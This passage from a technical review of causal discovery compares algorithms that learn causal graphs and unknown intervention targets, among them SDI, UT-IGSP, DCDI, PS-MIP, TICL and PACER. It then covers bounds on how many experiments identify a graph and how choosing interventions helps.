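| 5 | 85% | 20% |
| 8 | 71% | 12.5% |

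Ke and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to measure how much it contributes. They either replaced the guesses with random ones or scored every variable without leaving any out. SDI did much worse in both cases, even with only three variables. This matches the A–B calculation, since neither alternative gives any evidence about the direction of an arrow between two variables. SDI's own guesses worked almost as well as the true targets, so the method can evidently tolerate many wrong guesses as long as right ones are more common.

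Another experiment tested the hypothesis about unseen interventions more directly. For each of four graphs on three variables, Ke and colleagues trained one model with the causal graph and another in which every variable was predicted from all the others. They then gave both models the target of a new intervention and compared their predictions for the remaining variables. The causal model assigned the samples a higher average log-likelihood for all four graphs, by 0.04 to 0.08. This is a modest advantage on very small systems. The other model had arrows in both directions between every pair of variables, so the experiment doesn't show that the true graph predicts better than other acyclic graphs.

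On the larger Alarm and Barley networks, where SDI was given some of the arrows in advance, it missed three and five arrows respectively and made no other errors.

### How far the results can be trusted

The repository networks are simulators, although Ke and colleagues describe them as real-world datasets. Each consists of a graph and probability tables, from which a computer draws samples. Such a system is certain to have no cycles or hidden common causes, and it returns exactly to its baseline after every intervention. The Sachs network summarises what biologists believe about a set of proteins. SDI learned from samples of that network, not from the laboratory measurements behind it, so its six errors are weak evidence of how it would perform on real cells.

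Simulators also supply unlimited data, and SDI drew batches from them throughout its training. Lippe and colleagues tested SDI on limited data. They generated graphs with 25 variables and gave each method 5,000 undisturbed samples and 200 from an intervention on each variable, 10,000 in total. They tuned each method separately and averaged the results over 25 graphs of each type. SDI made 3.9 errors on chains and 16.1 on colliders, though both have 24 arrows. On full graphs, it got 153.9 of 300 arrows wrong.

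SDI works reasonably well on sparse graphs but has difficulty when a variable has many parents. One likely reason is that it rarely tests all the parents together. If a variable has 12 parents and the belief in each arrow is 0.5, on average only one in 4,096 sampled graphs contains all 12.

In the same study, SDI did worse on the repository networks than in the original paper. It averaged 4.0 errors on Asia, where Ke and colleagues had reported none in five runs, and 7.0 on Sachs. On Alarm, which it had to learn without knowing any arrows, it averaged 24.4. Lippe and colleagues note that these networks contain rare events and variables that their parents determine completely, which makes even the small ones difficult. The two studies used different set-ups, so the retest shows that SDI's scores depend on the experimental conditions but does not refute the original ones.

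No theorem guarantees that SDI will find the right graph, even with unlimited samples and known targets. The identifiability results for unknown targets guarantee only that the samples contain enough information to identify the graph. Lippe and colleagues observe that methods that merely penalise cycles commonly have no guarantee of finding the right graph and often settle on a suboptimal one.

They also give an example of how a learner of this kind could get stuck. Two switches are each on half the time, independently of each other, and a lamp is usually lit when exactly one of them is on. Knowing the position of one switch does not help predict the lamp, but knowing both helps a great deal. If the learner assigns probabilities close to 0 to both arrows from the switches to the lamp, it will almost never draw a graph that contains both, so it will almost never get evidence that they are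 useful together. The penalty on unnecessary arrows then keeps both probabilities low. In practice, ENCO, the method of Lippe and colleagues, still found both arrows in every test of this system.

ENCO does have a convergence theorem, but it requires a hard intervention on every variable, no hidden common causes, and several conditions on how well each variable predicts its effects. In the comparison with SDI, ENCO made no errors on Asia or Sachs and one on Alarm. SDI's scores are now mainly of historical interest. SDI was one of the first neural methods to learn a graph from both observational and interventional samples. Researchers soon changed its gradient, as in ENCO and DCDI, or extended it to choose its own interventions. More recent methods, including *MetaCaDI* (2025) and *SCOUT*, also infer the graph and the unknown intervention targets together.

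## Which other algorithms infer the graph and the unknown targets together?

SDI guesses one target per intervention, handles only discrete variables and has no guarantee of finding the right graph. Other algorithms learn the targets and the arrows together. They allow an intervention to have several targets, and most have some kind of guarantee, but they have more possibilities to search. With 20 variables and five interventions, each variable may or may not be a target of each intervention, so every candidate graph has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible lists of targets. The algorithms differ mainly in how they avoid checking them all.

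### Interventions as extra variables

In *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions* (2007), Eaton and Murphy added a yes-or-no variable to the graph for each intervention and learned its arrows along with the rest. These variables are the extra vertices of the augmented graph. Each one works like a switch that, when on, replaces its targets' usual mechanisms with new ones. A variable that two interventions target has a separate mechanism for each combination of the two switches. No arrow may point at a switch.

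This model covers everything from soft to hard interventions, but *The interventional Bayesian Gaussian equivalent score for Bayesian causal inference* (2022) notes that it needs more parameters. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs 8 probabilities, or 16 if one intervention targets it and 32 if two do.

The algorithm returns a probability for each arrow, averaged over all graphs, which is safer than a single best graph when samples are few and many graphs fit about equally well. There are too many graphs to add up one at a time, so it uses a shortcut that Koivisto and Sood published in 2004. A graph's score is a product with one factor per variable, and each factor depends only on that variable and its parents. If we put the variables in order, the parents of each one must come from those before it, but the order among those earlier variables makes no difference. The algorithm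 can therefore keep a running total for each set S of variables instead of each ordering:

total(S) = Σ_{i in S} total(S without i) × score(i, S without i)

Here i is the variable that comes last in S, and its score sums over all the sets of parents it could have among the others. Ten variables have 3,628,800 orderings but only 1,024 subsets. With d variables there are 2^d subsets, each with up to d candidates for last place, so the time grows as d × 2^d. A graph counts once for every ordering that fits it, so graphs with few arrows get extra weight in the average.

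Unknown targets increase d, and one intervention for each variable doubles it. For ten variables, the number of steps then rises from about 10,000 to 21 million, and for 13 variables from about 106,000 to 1.7 billion. Memory grows at the same rate, and 1.7 billion eight-byte numbers take up 14 gigabytes. Eaton and Murphy put the practical limit at about 20 variables in all, which is why their algorithm failed on the larger systems in the tests of SDI.

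The doubling is partly avoidable. Since nothing influences a switch, the switches can always come first, and the algorithm only has to go through sets of real variables. With 11 real variables and six interventions, this takes 17 × 2¹¹ steps instead of 17 × 2¹⁷, or 64 times fewer. In *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, a longer draft of the same work, Eaton and Murphy calculate that unknown targets then only double the time, provided that each variable is a target of at most one intervention. The slowdown was larger in practice. A run with 11 variables took 30 seconds with known targets and about 30 minutes with six interventions whose targets were unknown, although each variable in the longer run could have no more than two parents. Most of the time is spent scoring the possible parent sets. The time also still grows exponentially with the number of real variables,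 so the exact method is limited to about 20 of them.

Within these limits, the method recovered the arrows almost as well when it had to infer the targets as when it was given them, in simulations of a 12-variable model of car faults with two interventions. It needed fewer samples to find the targets than to find the other arrows. Eaton and Murphy also tried a procedure that needs less computation, which alternates between estimating the targets and estimating the graph given those targets. In preliminary tests, it got stuck on wrong answers more often than a search over both at once.

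Joint Causal Inference (JCI), which Mooij and colleagues first proposed in 2016, keeps the extra variables but lets the user choose the algorithm. The user pools the samples from all the experiments in one table, with a 0-or-1 label column like Z for each intervention. An algorithm for observational data then learns a graph over all the columns, and the arrows from the intervention columns point to the targets. Squires and colleagues explain that the algorithm must accept as background knowledge that no real variable influences an intervention column. It must also accept that an edge joins every pair of intervention columns, because a row with a 1 in one of them has a 0 in the rest.

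JCI has the speed and guarantees of the algorithm it runs. It can run PC, a standard algorithm that follows the same steps as the procedure based on Verma and Pearl's theorem, but PC requires a system without hidden common causes. JCI can allow hidden common causes if it runs FCI, the algorithm that Psi-FCI extends.

### A search over orderings

UT-IGSP, which Squires and colleagues published in 2020, searches some of the possible orderings of the variables. For each ordering, it builds a graph by drawing an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one unless the two are independent given all the other variables that come before the later one. An ordering that fits the true graph gives the fewest arrows. If the true graph is A → C ← B, for example, the ordering A, B, C gives the two true arrows, while C, A, B gives three because A and B are dependent given C.

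Counting arrows can identify only the Markov equivalence class, so UT-IGSP also counts targets:

score(ordering) = number of arrows + number of estimated targets in all interventions

A variable is an estimated target if its distribution given its parents in that graph differs between the interventional and observational samples. The table shows the scores for the chain A → B → C when an unknown intervention raises the variance of B's noise.

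| Ordering | Graph | Estimated targets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A → B → C | B | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| B, A, C or B, C, A | A ← B → C | A, B | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| C, B, A | A ← B ← C | A, B, C | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| A, C, B | Arrows between all three pairs | B, C | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| C, A, B | Arrows between all three pairs | A, B, C | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The first three graphs are equivalent and have two arrows each, so only the number of targets distinguishes them. That number is lowest for the true graph.

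Twenty variables have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, too many to score them all, so UT-IGSP moves from one ordering to another by reversing single arrows. It reverses an arrow only if the two variables it connects have the same parents, not counting the arrow itself. From the ordering C, B, A in the table, it can reverse C → B, which gives the fork and a score of 4. It can then reverse B → A, which gives the true chain and a score of 3. No further reversal lowers the score, so the search ends.

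Squires and colleagues prove that the search doesn't get stuck if the samples are unlimited and faithfulness holds for the interventions. UT-IGSP then returns a graph in the true interventional equivalence class and the true targets. They first combine the search over orderings with JCI and show that this combination, JCI-GSP, finds the right answer. They then show that UT-IGSP can make every move that JCI-GSP can.

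UT-IGSP can also make moves that JCI-GSP can't, and these matter with finite data. JCI-GSP treats the interventions as parents, so it can reverse an arrow only if the same interventions appear to target both ends. Missing a single change can therefore prevent it from reaching the true graph. In simulations, JCI-GSP did poorly at every sample size, although the same theorem applies to it.

Those simulations used 100 random linear systems with 20 variables. Each of five interventions had one target that the algorithms were given and up to three that they weren't, to imitate the side effects of gene editing. UT-IGSP was more accurate than two algorithms that treated the incomplete list of targets as complete. One of these, GIES, the search algorithm of Hauser and Bühlmann, became much worse as the number of hidden targets grew. UT-IGSP took less than a second per graph, and about 20 seconds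 for a graph with 100 variables.

It is that fast only because simple tests of regression coefficients and variances are enough in linear Gaussian systems. UT-IGSP can handle other systems with more general tests, but these can be slow. According to Brouillard and colleagues, one common test takes time proportional to the cube of the number of samples.

### Two masks and gradient descent

DCDI, a neural method from Brouillard and colleagues, also from 2020, searches for the graph and targets with the highest penalised score. Like SDI, it keeps a probability for each possible arrow and draws a mask of zeros and ones for the inputs of its neural networks. It adds a second mask for the targets, with one row per intervention and one column per variable. For 20 variables and 20 interventions, DCDI learns 380 arrow probabilities and 400 target probabilities.

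Each variable has one network for its usual mechanism and another for each intervention. If the second mask has a 1 for variable j in intervention k, the network for that intervention predicts j. Otherwise, the usual network does. The penalty on targets keeps the mask from filling up with ones.

In each training step, DCDI draws both masks, measures the fit on a batch of samples, and adjusts the networks and the probabilities. The masks contain only zeros and ones, so the fit has no slope with respect to them. DCDI therefore uses a smooth approximation of the masks to compute the gradient. Brouillard and colleagues expect this to give less noisy gradients than SDI's formula. DCDI also doesn't have to pick a single target, whereas SDI picks one in every round.

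To exclude cycles, DCDI requires that

trace(e^P) − d = 0

where P is the table of arrow probabilities for d variables, and the trace is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. The exponential of a table is the sum I + P + P²/2 + P³/6 + …, where I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal of P² adds up all the loops of two arrows, each weighted by the product of its probabilities. The diagonal of P³ does the same for loops of three arrows, and so on. Since I contributes exactly d, the left-hand side is zero only if there are no loops of any length.

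For two variables, with probabilities of 0.9 for A → B and 0.6 for B → A, the left-hand side of the constraint is 0.56. It falls to 0.09 if the second probability is 0.1, and to 0 if that arrow is absent. A cycle A → B → C → A in which every arrow has probability 1 gives 0.50, whereas SDI's penalty on two-way arrows would not apply to it. DCDI enforces the constraint gradually by solving a series of problems that penalize violations more and more heavily, so it considers cyclic graphs along the way.

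Brouillard and colleagues compared DCDI with UT-IGSP on graphs of 20 variables with an average of 20 or 80 arrows. The mechanisms were linear, nonlinear with additive noise, or neural networks. There were 20 hard interventions with up to two hidden targets each, and 10,000 samples in total. DCDI recovered the graphs better overall, except on systems that were both linear and sparse. This makes sense because UT-IGSP can use its simplest and most reliable tests on linear data, and its search works less well when there are many arrows.

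DCDI computes a matrix exponential for its acyclicity constraint at every step. This takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables, so going from 20 to 100 variables makes this computation 125 times slower.

ENCO, the method of Lippe and colleagues that outperformed SDI, is a variant without the constraint. It uses separate numbers for whether two variables are adjacent and for which way the arrow points. However, ENCO must be given the target of each intervention, so it infers the graph but not the targets.

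### A certificate that no better graph exists

Greedy search and gradient descent can both stop at a graph that isn't the best one, and the user can't tell when this has happened. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (Xu, Taeb and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for linear Gaussian systems. It uses a mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, such as 1 for an arrow that is present and 0 for one that is absent. Software that solves these problems also computes a bound on how good any solution could be. When the best solution so far reaches the bound, the user knows that no better one exists.

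The score again combines the fit with penalties for arrows and targets. Optimising it directly is slow, because the choice of graph, the choice of targets and the regression coefficients all affect one another. The method of Xu and colleagues, PS-MIP, splits the problem into smaller ones:

1. For each variable and each possible set of parents, it tries every combination of interventions that could have targeted the variable. All the datasets in which the variable is not a target share a single regression on its parents. In the others, a hard intervention has cut the variable off from its parents, so there is only a variance to fit.
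2. It keeps the best combination for each set of parents, together with its score.
3. The mixed-integer program chooses one set of parents for each variable, so that the total score is as low as possible and there are no cycles. To rule out cycles, it gives every variable a position in an ordering and requires parents to come before their children.

Suppose A causes B in the usual pair. Half the samples are observational, and the other half come from an experiment that replaces B with random values from N(0, 4). A group that makes up a share w of the samples and has leftover variance v adds w × (1 + ln v) to the score, and each arrow or target adds 0.1.

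| Variable | Parents | Score if not a target | Score if a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| A | B | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| B | None | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| B | A | 2.11 | 1.89 |

Choosing the lowest score for each variable gives a total of 2.75, but it makes A and B each other's parents, which is a cycle. Among the acyclic graphs, A → B scores 1.00 + 1.89 = 2.89, B → A scores 2.95, and the graph without an arrow scores 3.10. The program therefore correctly chooses A → B with B as the target.

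Xu and colleagues tested PS-MIP on 60 simulated systems, with three penalty settings each. Each system had 1,000 observational samples and 200 from each of five interventions, which targeted up to half of the variables. The time limit was one hour. The table shows how many of the 30 fits in each row had a certificate of optimality, for PS-MIP and for the direct version of the program.

| Variables | Average arrows | PS-MIP, certified | Direct program, certified | PS-MIP, median time | UT-IGSP, median time |
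|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 21 | 1.4 s | 0.15 s |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 5 | 7.7 s | 0.32 s |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 2 | 14 s | 0.27 s |
| 20 | 40 | 10 | 2 | Over 1 hour | 0.48 s |
| 30 | 30 | 26 | 4 | 57 s | 0.57 s |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 0 | Over 1 hour | 0.67 s |

In total, PS-MIP certified 126 of 180 fits, and the direct program certified 34. When PS-MIP runs out of time, it still returns its best graph and a limit on how far that graph's score could be from the optimum. For the largest and densest systems, the median limit was 5.6%.

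With the extra time, PS-MIP generally found more true arrows than UT-IGSP at the same rate of false ones, most clearly with 20 and 30 variables. It also reported fewer false targets in the denser graphs. The Gaussian version of DCDI produced no usable results within the hour. These simulations meet all of PS-MIP's assumptions, however, so they show the method at its best. The algorithm of Gamella and colleagues did badly on the same data because it assumes that interventions leave the coefficients unchanged, whereas hard interventions remove them.

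The certificate also covers only the graphs that remain after a screening step. With 30 variables and five interventions, each variable has 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, combinations of parents and interventions to try. PS-MIP therefore begins by using the observational samples to discard pairs of variables that are unlikely to be adjacent. This step kept between 92% and 99% of the true arrows, depending on the size and density of the graphs, and the program cannot recover the rest. Even without this step, the graph with the best score on a finite sample may not be the true one.

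### Training on simulated systems

Another approach is to train a classifier on simulated systems whose graphs are known, then apply it to the real data. Such classifiers are fast once trained, but they can fail on systems unlike the simulated ones. In *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (dated 2024 but released in February 2026), Chen, Ding and colleagues generate the simulations only after seeing the real data. Their method, TICL, is for discrete variables.

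TICL first stacks the datasets and adds the intervention columns, as in JCI. It then takes a rough graph from a faster algorithm and adds, removes or reverses one edge at a time. After each change, it refits the probability tables to the real data. It always accepts a change that improves the fit and sometimes accepts one that doesn't, so it visits many plausible graphs instead of settling on one. By default, TICL collects 400 of these graphs and simulates 10,000 samples from each.

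This gives 400 datasets that resemble the real one and have known graphs. TICL uses them to train two classifiers, one that predicts whether two variables are adjacent and one that predicts whether three variables form a v-structure. The classifiers replace the PC algorithm's independence tests, which depend on a fixed threshold, with rules that suit the data. An edge between an intervention column and a real variable marks that variable as a target. Chen and colleagues prove that TICL finds the true interventional equivalence class with unlimited samples, assuming faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

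They tested it on 14 networks from the Bayesian Network Repository, with a soft intervention on one variable in five. The table compares TICL with UT-IGSP and with JCI running BLIP, which can supply TICL's rough graph. Errors are structural Hamming distances between equivalence classes. The F1 score for targets is 1 if the method finds every target and reports no false ones, and 0 if it finds none.

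| Network | Variables | Errors: TICL | Errors: JCI with BLIP | Errors: UT-IGSP | Target F1: TICL | Target F1: JCI with BLIP | Target F1: UT-IGSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Sachs | 11 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Alarm | 37 | 9 | 18 | 70 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Barley | 48 | 55 | 39 | Crashed | 0.83 | 0.34 | Crashed |
| Pathfinder | 109 | 187 | 207 | 1,348 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

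TICL had the best or tied-best target score on all 14 networks. Its advantage in finding the graph is smaller. It made fewer errors than JCI with BLIP on 12 networks, but often only slightly fewer, so much of its accuracy may come from the rough graph. UT-IGSP did poorly on these networks but well on linear Gaussian data. The rare events and fully determined variables in the repository networks make independence tests unreliable.

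The same experiment included ENCO, which received the true targets but made 41 errors on Sachs and 236 on Alarm, far more than in its comparison with SDI. The interventions probably account for most of the difference. Lippe and colleagues used hard interventions on every variable, as ENCO's theorem requires, while Chen and colleagues used soft interventions on a fifth of the variables. AVICI, a pretrained classifier, also received the true targets and made 37 errors on Sachs.

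### Thousands of variables

Gene experiments can involve thousands of variables, far more than any method above handled in these tests. *PACER* (Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues, 2026) reaches that scale, but it must be given the targets and assumes hard interventions.

PACER gains most of its speed by generating only acyclic graphs. It gives each variable a weight and samples a random ordering in which variables with higher weights tend to come first. It then adds arrows at random, but only from earlier variables to later ones. If A comes before B with probability 0.8, and the arrow A → B has a probability of 0.9 when that happens, the arrow appears in 72% of the graphs. Because no graph can contain a cycle, PACER doesn't need DCDI's acyclicity constraint. The time per step grows with the square of the number of variables instead of the cube. For linear Gaussian systems, a formula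 gives the average score over all the graphs PACER could generate, so it doesn't need to sample them.

In simulations with a six-hour limit, DCDI did not finish on problems with 40 or more variables, even when the targets were known. Brouillard and colleagues had reported running it on 100 variables, so its practical limit depends on the settings and the time available. PACER can be up to about 100 times faster than methods that penalise cycles.

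Viñas Torné and colleagues leave unknown targets to future work. One way to handle them would be to add a second mask like DCDI's. With 1,000 variables and 1,000 interventions, the mask would have a million entries, about as many as the table of arrows, so it would not be too large. The mechanisms are a bigger obstacle, because DCDI has a separate network for every combination of variable and intervention, which would mean a million networks. Hard interventions would make this easier, since a target's new distribution doesn't depend on any parents and needs only a few parameters.

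The table summarises the methods. The sizes count only real variables, and all the guarantees except those for JCI with FCI assume no hidden common causes.

| Method | Data | Interventions | Largest system tested | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eaton and Murphy, exact version | Discrete or linear Gaussian | Soft or hard | 12 variables | Exact arrow probabilities, given the prior |
| JCI | Depends on the algorithm | Soft or hard | 109, with BLIP | Depends on the algorithm |
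| UT-IGSP | Any, with a suitable test | Soft or hard | 109 | True equivalence class and targets, with unlimited samples |
| DCDI | Continuous | Soft or hard | 20 with hidden targets, 100 for running time | Highest score gives the true class and targets, but the search may miss it |
| ENCO | Discrete or continuous | Hard, with known single targets | 109 in the tests above | True graph, with an intervention on every variable and further conditions |
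| PS-MIP | Linear Gaussian | Hard | 30 | Best score among the graphs left after screening, if it finishes |
| TICL | Discrete | Soft or hard | 109 | True equivalence class, with unlimited samples |
| PACER | Discrete or continuous | Hard, with known targets | About 1,000 or more | No cycles, but not necessarily the true graph |

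## How many interventions are needed, and how much does choosing them help?

All the algorithms above work with whatever interventions they are given. In a laboratory, each intervention takes time and money, and a learner that can only wait for disturbances may wait a long time for a useful one. So it matters how few interventions can identify a graph, and how much an experimenter gains by choosing them well.

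The classic answers are worst-case bounds, which hold whatever the true graph is. They assume unlimited samples, faithfulness, and a system without cycles or hidden common causes. An experiment here means a set of variables to randomise and all the samples drawn while randomising them. If the set is empty, the experiment is passive observation.

### One variable at a time

The textbook test for a direct influence varies one variable while holding all the others fixed. For ten genes with three expression levels each, this could take 45 × 3⁸ = 295,245 experiments, since there are 45 pairs and 3⁸ ways to fix the other eight genes. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) prove in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* that, for any N above 2, N − 1 experiments are enough if each one randomises a single variable and the learner tests for conditional independences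 in the results. The ten genes would therefore need at most nine experiments.

Their proof uses two facts about randomising a variable X. The experiment removes only the arrows into X, so its samples still show which of the other variables are adjacent to each other. It also gives the direction of every edge at X, as shown earlier. After N − 1 experiments, only one variable has not been randomised, and the experiments on its neighbours have already given the directions of its edges.

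Fewer experiments can fail when every pair of variables is adjacent and the learner happens to randomise effects before their causes. After N − 2 experiments, two variables have not been randomised, and both influence all the others. The experiments have shown that these two are adjacent, but not which influences the other. Choosing each target based on earlier results does not lower the bound, because with bad luck every choice still falls on a variable that influences none of the remaining ones. Observational samples don't lower it either, since they reveal no directions in such a graph.

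### Many variables at once

An experiment can reveal more if it randomises several variables independently of one another, but it reveals nothing about pairs in which both are randomised. In their later paper, Eberhardt and colleagues call an experiment a directional test for a pair if it randomises exactly one of the two variables. If the two are dependent under every conditioning set, there is an arrow from the randomised variable to the other. Otherwise, the arrow may point the other way or there may be none. An experiment that randomises neither is an adjacency test, which shows whether there is an arrow but not always which way it points.

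A directional test and an adjacency test together settle any pair. So do two directional tests that randomise each of the variables in turn.

The quickest way to give every pair a directional test is to keep halving. With eight variables, this takes three experiments.

| Experiment | Randomised | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X1, X2, X3, X4 | X5, X6, X7, X8 |
| 2 | X1, X2, X5, X6 | X3, X4, X7, X8 |
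| 3 | X1, X3, X5, X7 | X2, X4, X6, X8 |

Experiment 1 tests the 16 pairs with one variable in each half. Experiment 2 splits each half in two and tests 8 more pairs, and experiment 3 tests the last 4 of the 28 pairs.

All three experiments randomise X1, which leaves one ambiguity. If X8 is independent of X1 in all of them, the learner can't tell whether X8 influences X1 or no arrow joins them. A passive observation resolves this ambiguity by testing every pair for adjacency, so eight variables take four experiments. Without X1, the other seven variables need only the three experiments, because each of their pairs also gets an adjacency test or a second directional test.

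N variables generally require log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down. A thousand variables therefore take ten experiments instead of 999. A learner that already has observational samples, as in the black-box task, needs log₂(N) interventions, rounded up.

No fixed plan can do better in the worst case. If every pair of variables is adjacent, an experiment tests direction only between the variables it randomises and those it doesn't. The larger group contains at least half the variables, and the pairs within it are still untested, so each experiment can at best halve the largest untested group.

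Sets drawn at random need fewer experiments on average. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) cites an earlier result that the expected number is then of order log log N. To see why, suppose a thousand variables have an arrow between every pair, and the learner randomises a random half of them. This reveals the direction of every arrow between the two halves. It also reveals the order of two variables in the same half if a variable from the other half lies between them. Only unbroken runs from one half stay unordered, and the longest run typically has about ten variables. Each further experiment can halve all the runs at once, so about four more are enough, for a total of about five.

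Real experiments can rarely randomise half of a large system. If an experiment can randomise at most k variables, and k is less than N/2, Eberhardt and colleagues give a plan that takes

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k)

experiments. For 16 variables and k = 4, that is 3 + 4 = 7. They state that this number is also necessary in the worst case, but six experiments can do the job. Leave one variable alone throughout, and randomise six others in one experiment each. Give each of the remaining nine a different pair of experiments, one from the first three and one from the last three. Every experiment then randomises exactly four variables. No two variables have the same schedule, so every pair gets a directional test. Two variables also take up at most four of the six experiments, so every pair gets an adjacency test as well.

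### Soft interventions in a single experiment

Soft interventions appear to do much better still. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines prove that one experiment is enough if it can target many variables "simultaneously and independently", though soft interventions also need N − 1 experiments if each experiment targets one variable.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that an intervention on both ends of an edge can't determine its direction, because here the two ends are intervened on independently. One of their examples of a soft intervention adds $10,000 a year to people's existing incomes. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a person gets the money, and a separate toss decides whether they get a health check. Each toss is an extra vertex with an arrow to one variable, like Z in the augmented graph, and its result varies from person to person within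 the experiment. The learner can therefore look for v-structures with each toss separately. If a single toss decided both, it would be one intervention with two targets, and the earlier finding would apply.

An experiment of this kind therefore contains many conditions. With ten variables and nine coins, there are 512 combinations of heads and tails. Part of the saving comes from counting all these conditions as one experiment, since hard interventions would also fit into one experiment if a coin decided, person by person, whether to randomise each variable. Eberhardt and Scheines also warn that soft interventions require more samples. They leave all the arrows in place, so the independence tests have to condition on more variables and need more data to be equally reliable. Interventions can't be combined this way in the black-box task, because only one disturbance is in force at a time.

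### When the targets arrive at random

Suppose the learner has no control over its interventions, and each one hits one of M variables, all equally likely. When j variables have already had a turn, the next new one takes M/(M − j) interventions on average. Adding these up gives

M × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

which is 21.7 for eight variables and 41.3 for 13. The last missing variable alone accounts for 8 or 13 of them. To be 95% sure of having seen every variable, the learner needs 38 interventions for eight variables and 70 for 13.

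However, the learner seldom needs to intervene on every variable. Choo and Shiragur describe which edges still need interventions after the observational data has been used. An edge is covered if its two ends have the same parents, apart from each other. Reversing a covered edge gives an observationally equivalent graph, and among single-variable interventions, only one on an end of that edge can determine its direction. Once every covered edge has had such an intervention, the directions of all the other edges follow.

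In a chain whose source is at one end, only the first edge is covered, so an intervention on either of the first two variables identifies the whole graph. In a full graph, the covered edges join neighbours in the causal order, so each pair of neighbours must include at least one target. The table applies this rule to random targets, assuming unlimited samples. The last column shows the worst-case number of interventions for the best strategy that chooses one target at a time.

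| System | Random, until every variable has been hit | Random, until the graph is identifiable | Random without repeats, until the graph is identifiable | Chosen, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, 8 variables | 21.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Full graph, 8 variables | 21.7 | 9.6 | 5.8 | 7 |
| Chain, 13 variables | 41.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 3 |
| Full graph, 13 variables | 41.3 | 19.1 | 10.2 | 12 |

The random columns are averages, so they can be lower than the worst case for chosen targets. On the full graphs, a learner that only avoided repeating targets would save nearly half of its interventions. Much of the benefit of controlling the target may therefore come from avoiding repeats rather than from choosing targets cleverly.

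For very large systems, *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) gives guarantees that also hold when only some of the variables are intervened on. Each variable has the same probability of receiving a hard intervention, and the targets are known. The learner uses the observed shifts to put the variables in a causal order. The error is the share of true arrows that point backwards in that order.

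These guarantees need a weaker condition than faithfulness. An intervention on one variable must shift the distribution of another by more than a threshold ε exactly when a directed path leads from the first to the second. The condition concerns only shifts in single variables, not conditional independences, so it can hold even with hidden common causes. But the learner gets only an order of the variables, not the arrows between them.

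An arrow is safe if either of its ends was a target, or if some other intervention shifted the effect but not the cause. If half the variables are targets, on average a quarter of the arrows have no target at either end, so the expected error is at most 25%. How this error changes as the number of variables d grows depends on the kind of graph.

| Random graph | Expected share of arrows reversed | Typical deviation from that share |
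|---|---|---|
| Dense: each pair has an arrow with a fixed probability | Shrinks at least as fast as 1/d | Order 1/√d |
| Sparse: the average number of arrows per variable is fixed | Stays below a constant | Order log(d)/√d |
| Scale-free: a few hubs have very many arrows | Stays below a constant | Order d^(β − 1/2), which shrinks if β is below 1/2 |

In the last row, β is 1/(γ − 1), where a larger γ means large hubs are rarer. If γ is 4, the deviation shrinks as d^(−1/6), so having 100 times as many variables only about halves it.

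The result for dense graphs is reassuring about the share of errors, but the number of reversed arrows may still grow in proportion to d. For sparse graphs, which are more realistic in genomics, the theorem guarantees that results on different large systems will be similar, but they could all be poor. These guarantees also assume that the distributions are known, so they don't establish how many samples are needed to detect a shift of ε.

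### Choosing from the graph

A learner that can choose its targets can start from the edges that observation left undirected. Hauser and Bühlmann (2013), in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*, develop two such methods for hard interventions. One picks the single variable whose intervention leaves the fewest undirected edges in the worst case. The other picks a set of variables of any size.

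For interventions on sets of variables, they prove a bound that depends on the graph's largest clique, where a clique is a group of variables with an undirected edge between every pair. If the largest clique has ω variables, log₂(ω) interventions, rounded up, are enough and in the worst case necessary. To choose the interventions, we colour the variables so that no two joined by an undirected edge share a colour, which takes exactly ω colours in graphs of this type. We then number the colours in binary, and each intervention targets the variables whose colour number has a 1 in a particular place. Variables joined by an undirected edge have different numbers, so at least one intervention targets only one of them.

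For a full graph of eight variables, ω is 8, and the bound gives the same three interventions as before. For a chain of any length, ω is 2, so one intervention that targets alternate variables together determines all the arrows. This method can disturb many variables, though. In simulations with unlimited samples, it needed the fewest interventions but disturbed slightly more variables in total than picking single targets at random and skipping variables whose edges were already settled.

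The same simulations covered 4,000 random systems with 10 to 40 variables and about three edges per variable. Skipping settled variables improved results over purely random targeting, and choosing single targets optimally improved them further, but by less. The simple rule of always choosing the variable with the most undirected edges did as well as the optimal choice, within the margin of error.

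Choo and Shiragur report an adaptive method that learns the graph with a number of interventions within a factor of order log N of the fewest that someone who already knew the graph would need to verify it. They also show that the gap can be far wider when only some arrows matter. For certain graphs, one well-placed intervention would settle all of those arrows, but a learner that doesn't know where to place it may have to intervene on at least one end of each of them.

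### Choosing from the learner's beliefs

Graph-based designs rely on the undirected graph being correct. If finite data led to a wrong graph, even a perfect choice of interventions may not recover the true causal graph. A Bayesian learner instead keeps a probability for each candidate graph and picks the target with the highest expected information gain, the average amount by which the result would reduce its uncertainty.

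If the three equivalent candidates for the chain A → B → C are equally likely, the learner lacks log₂(3) = 1.58 bits of information. Intervening on B distinguishes all three and so provides all the missing information, while intervening on A only separates the true chain from the other two and provides 0.92 bits on average. The learner should therefore intervene on B. With many variables, the learner can't list all the graphs and has to estimate the information gain from each intervention using a sample of them.

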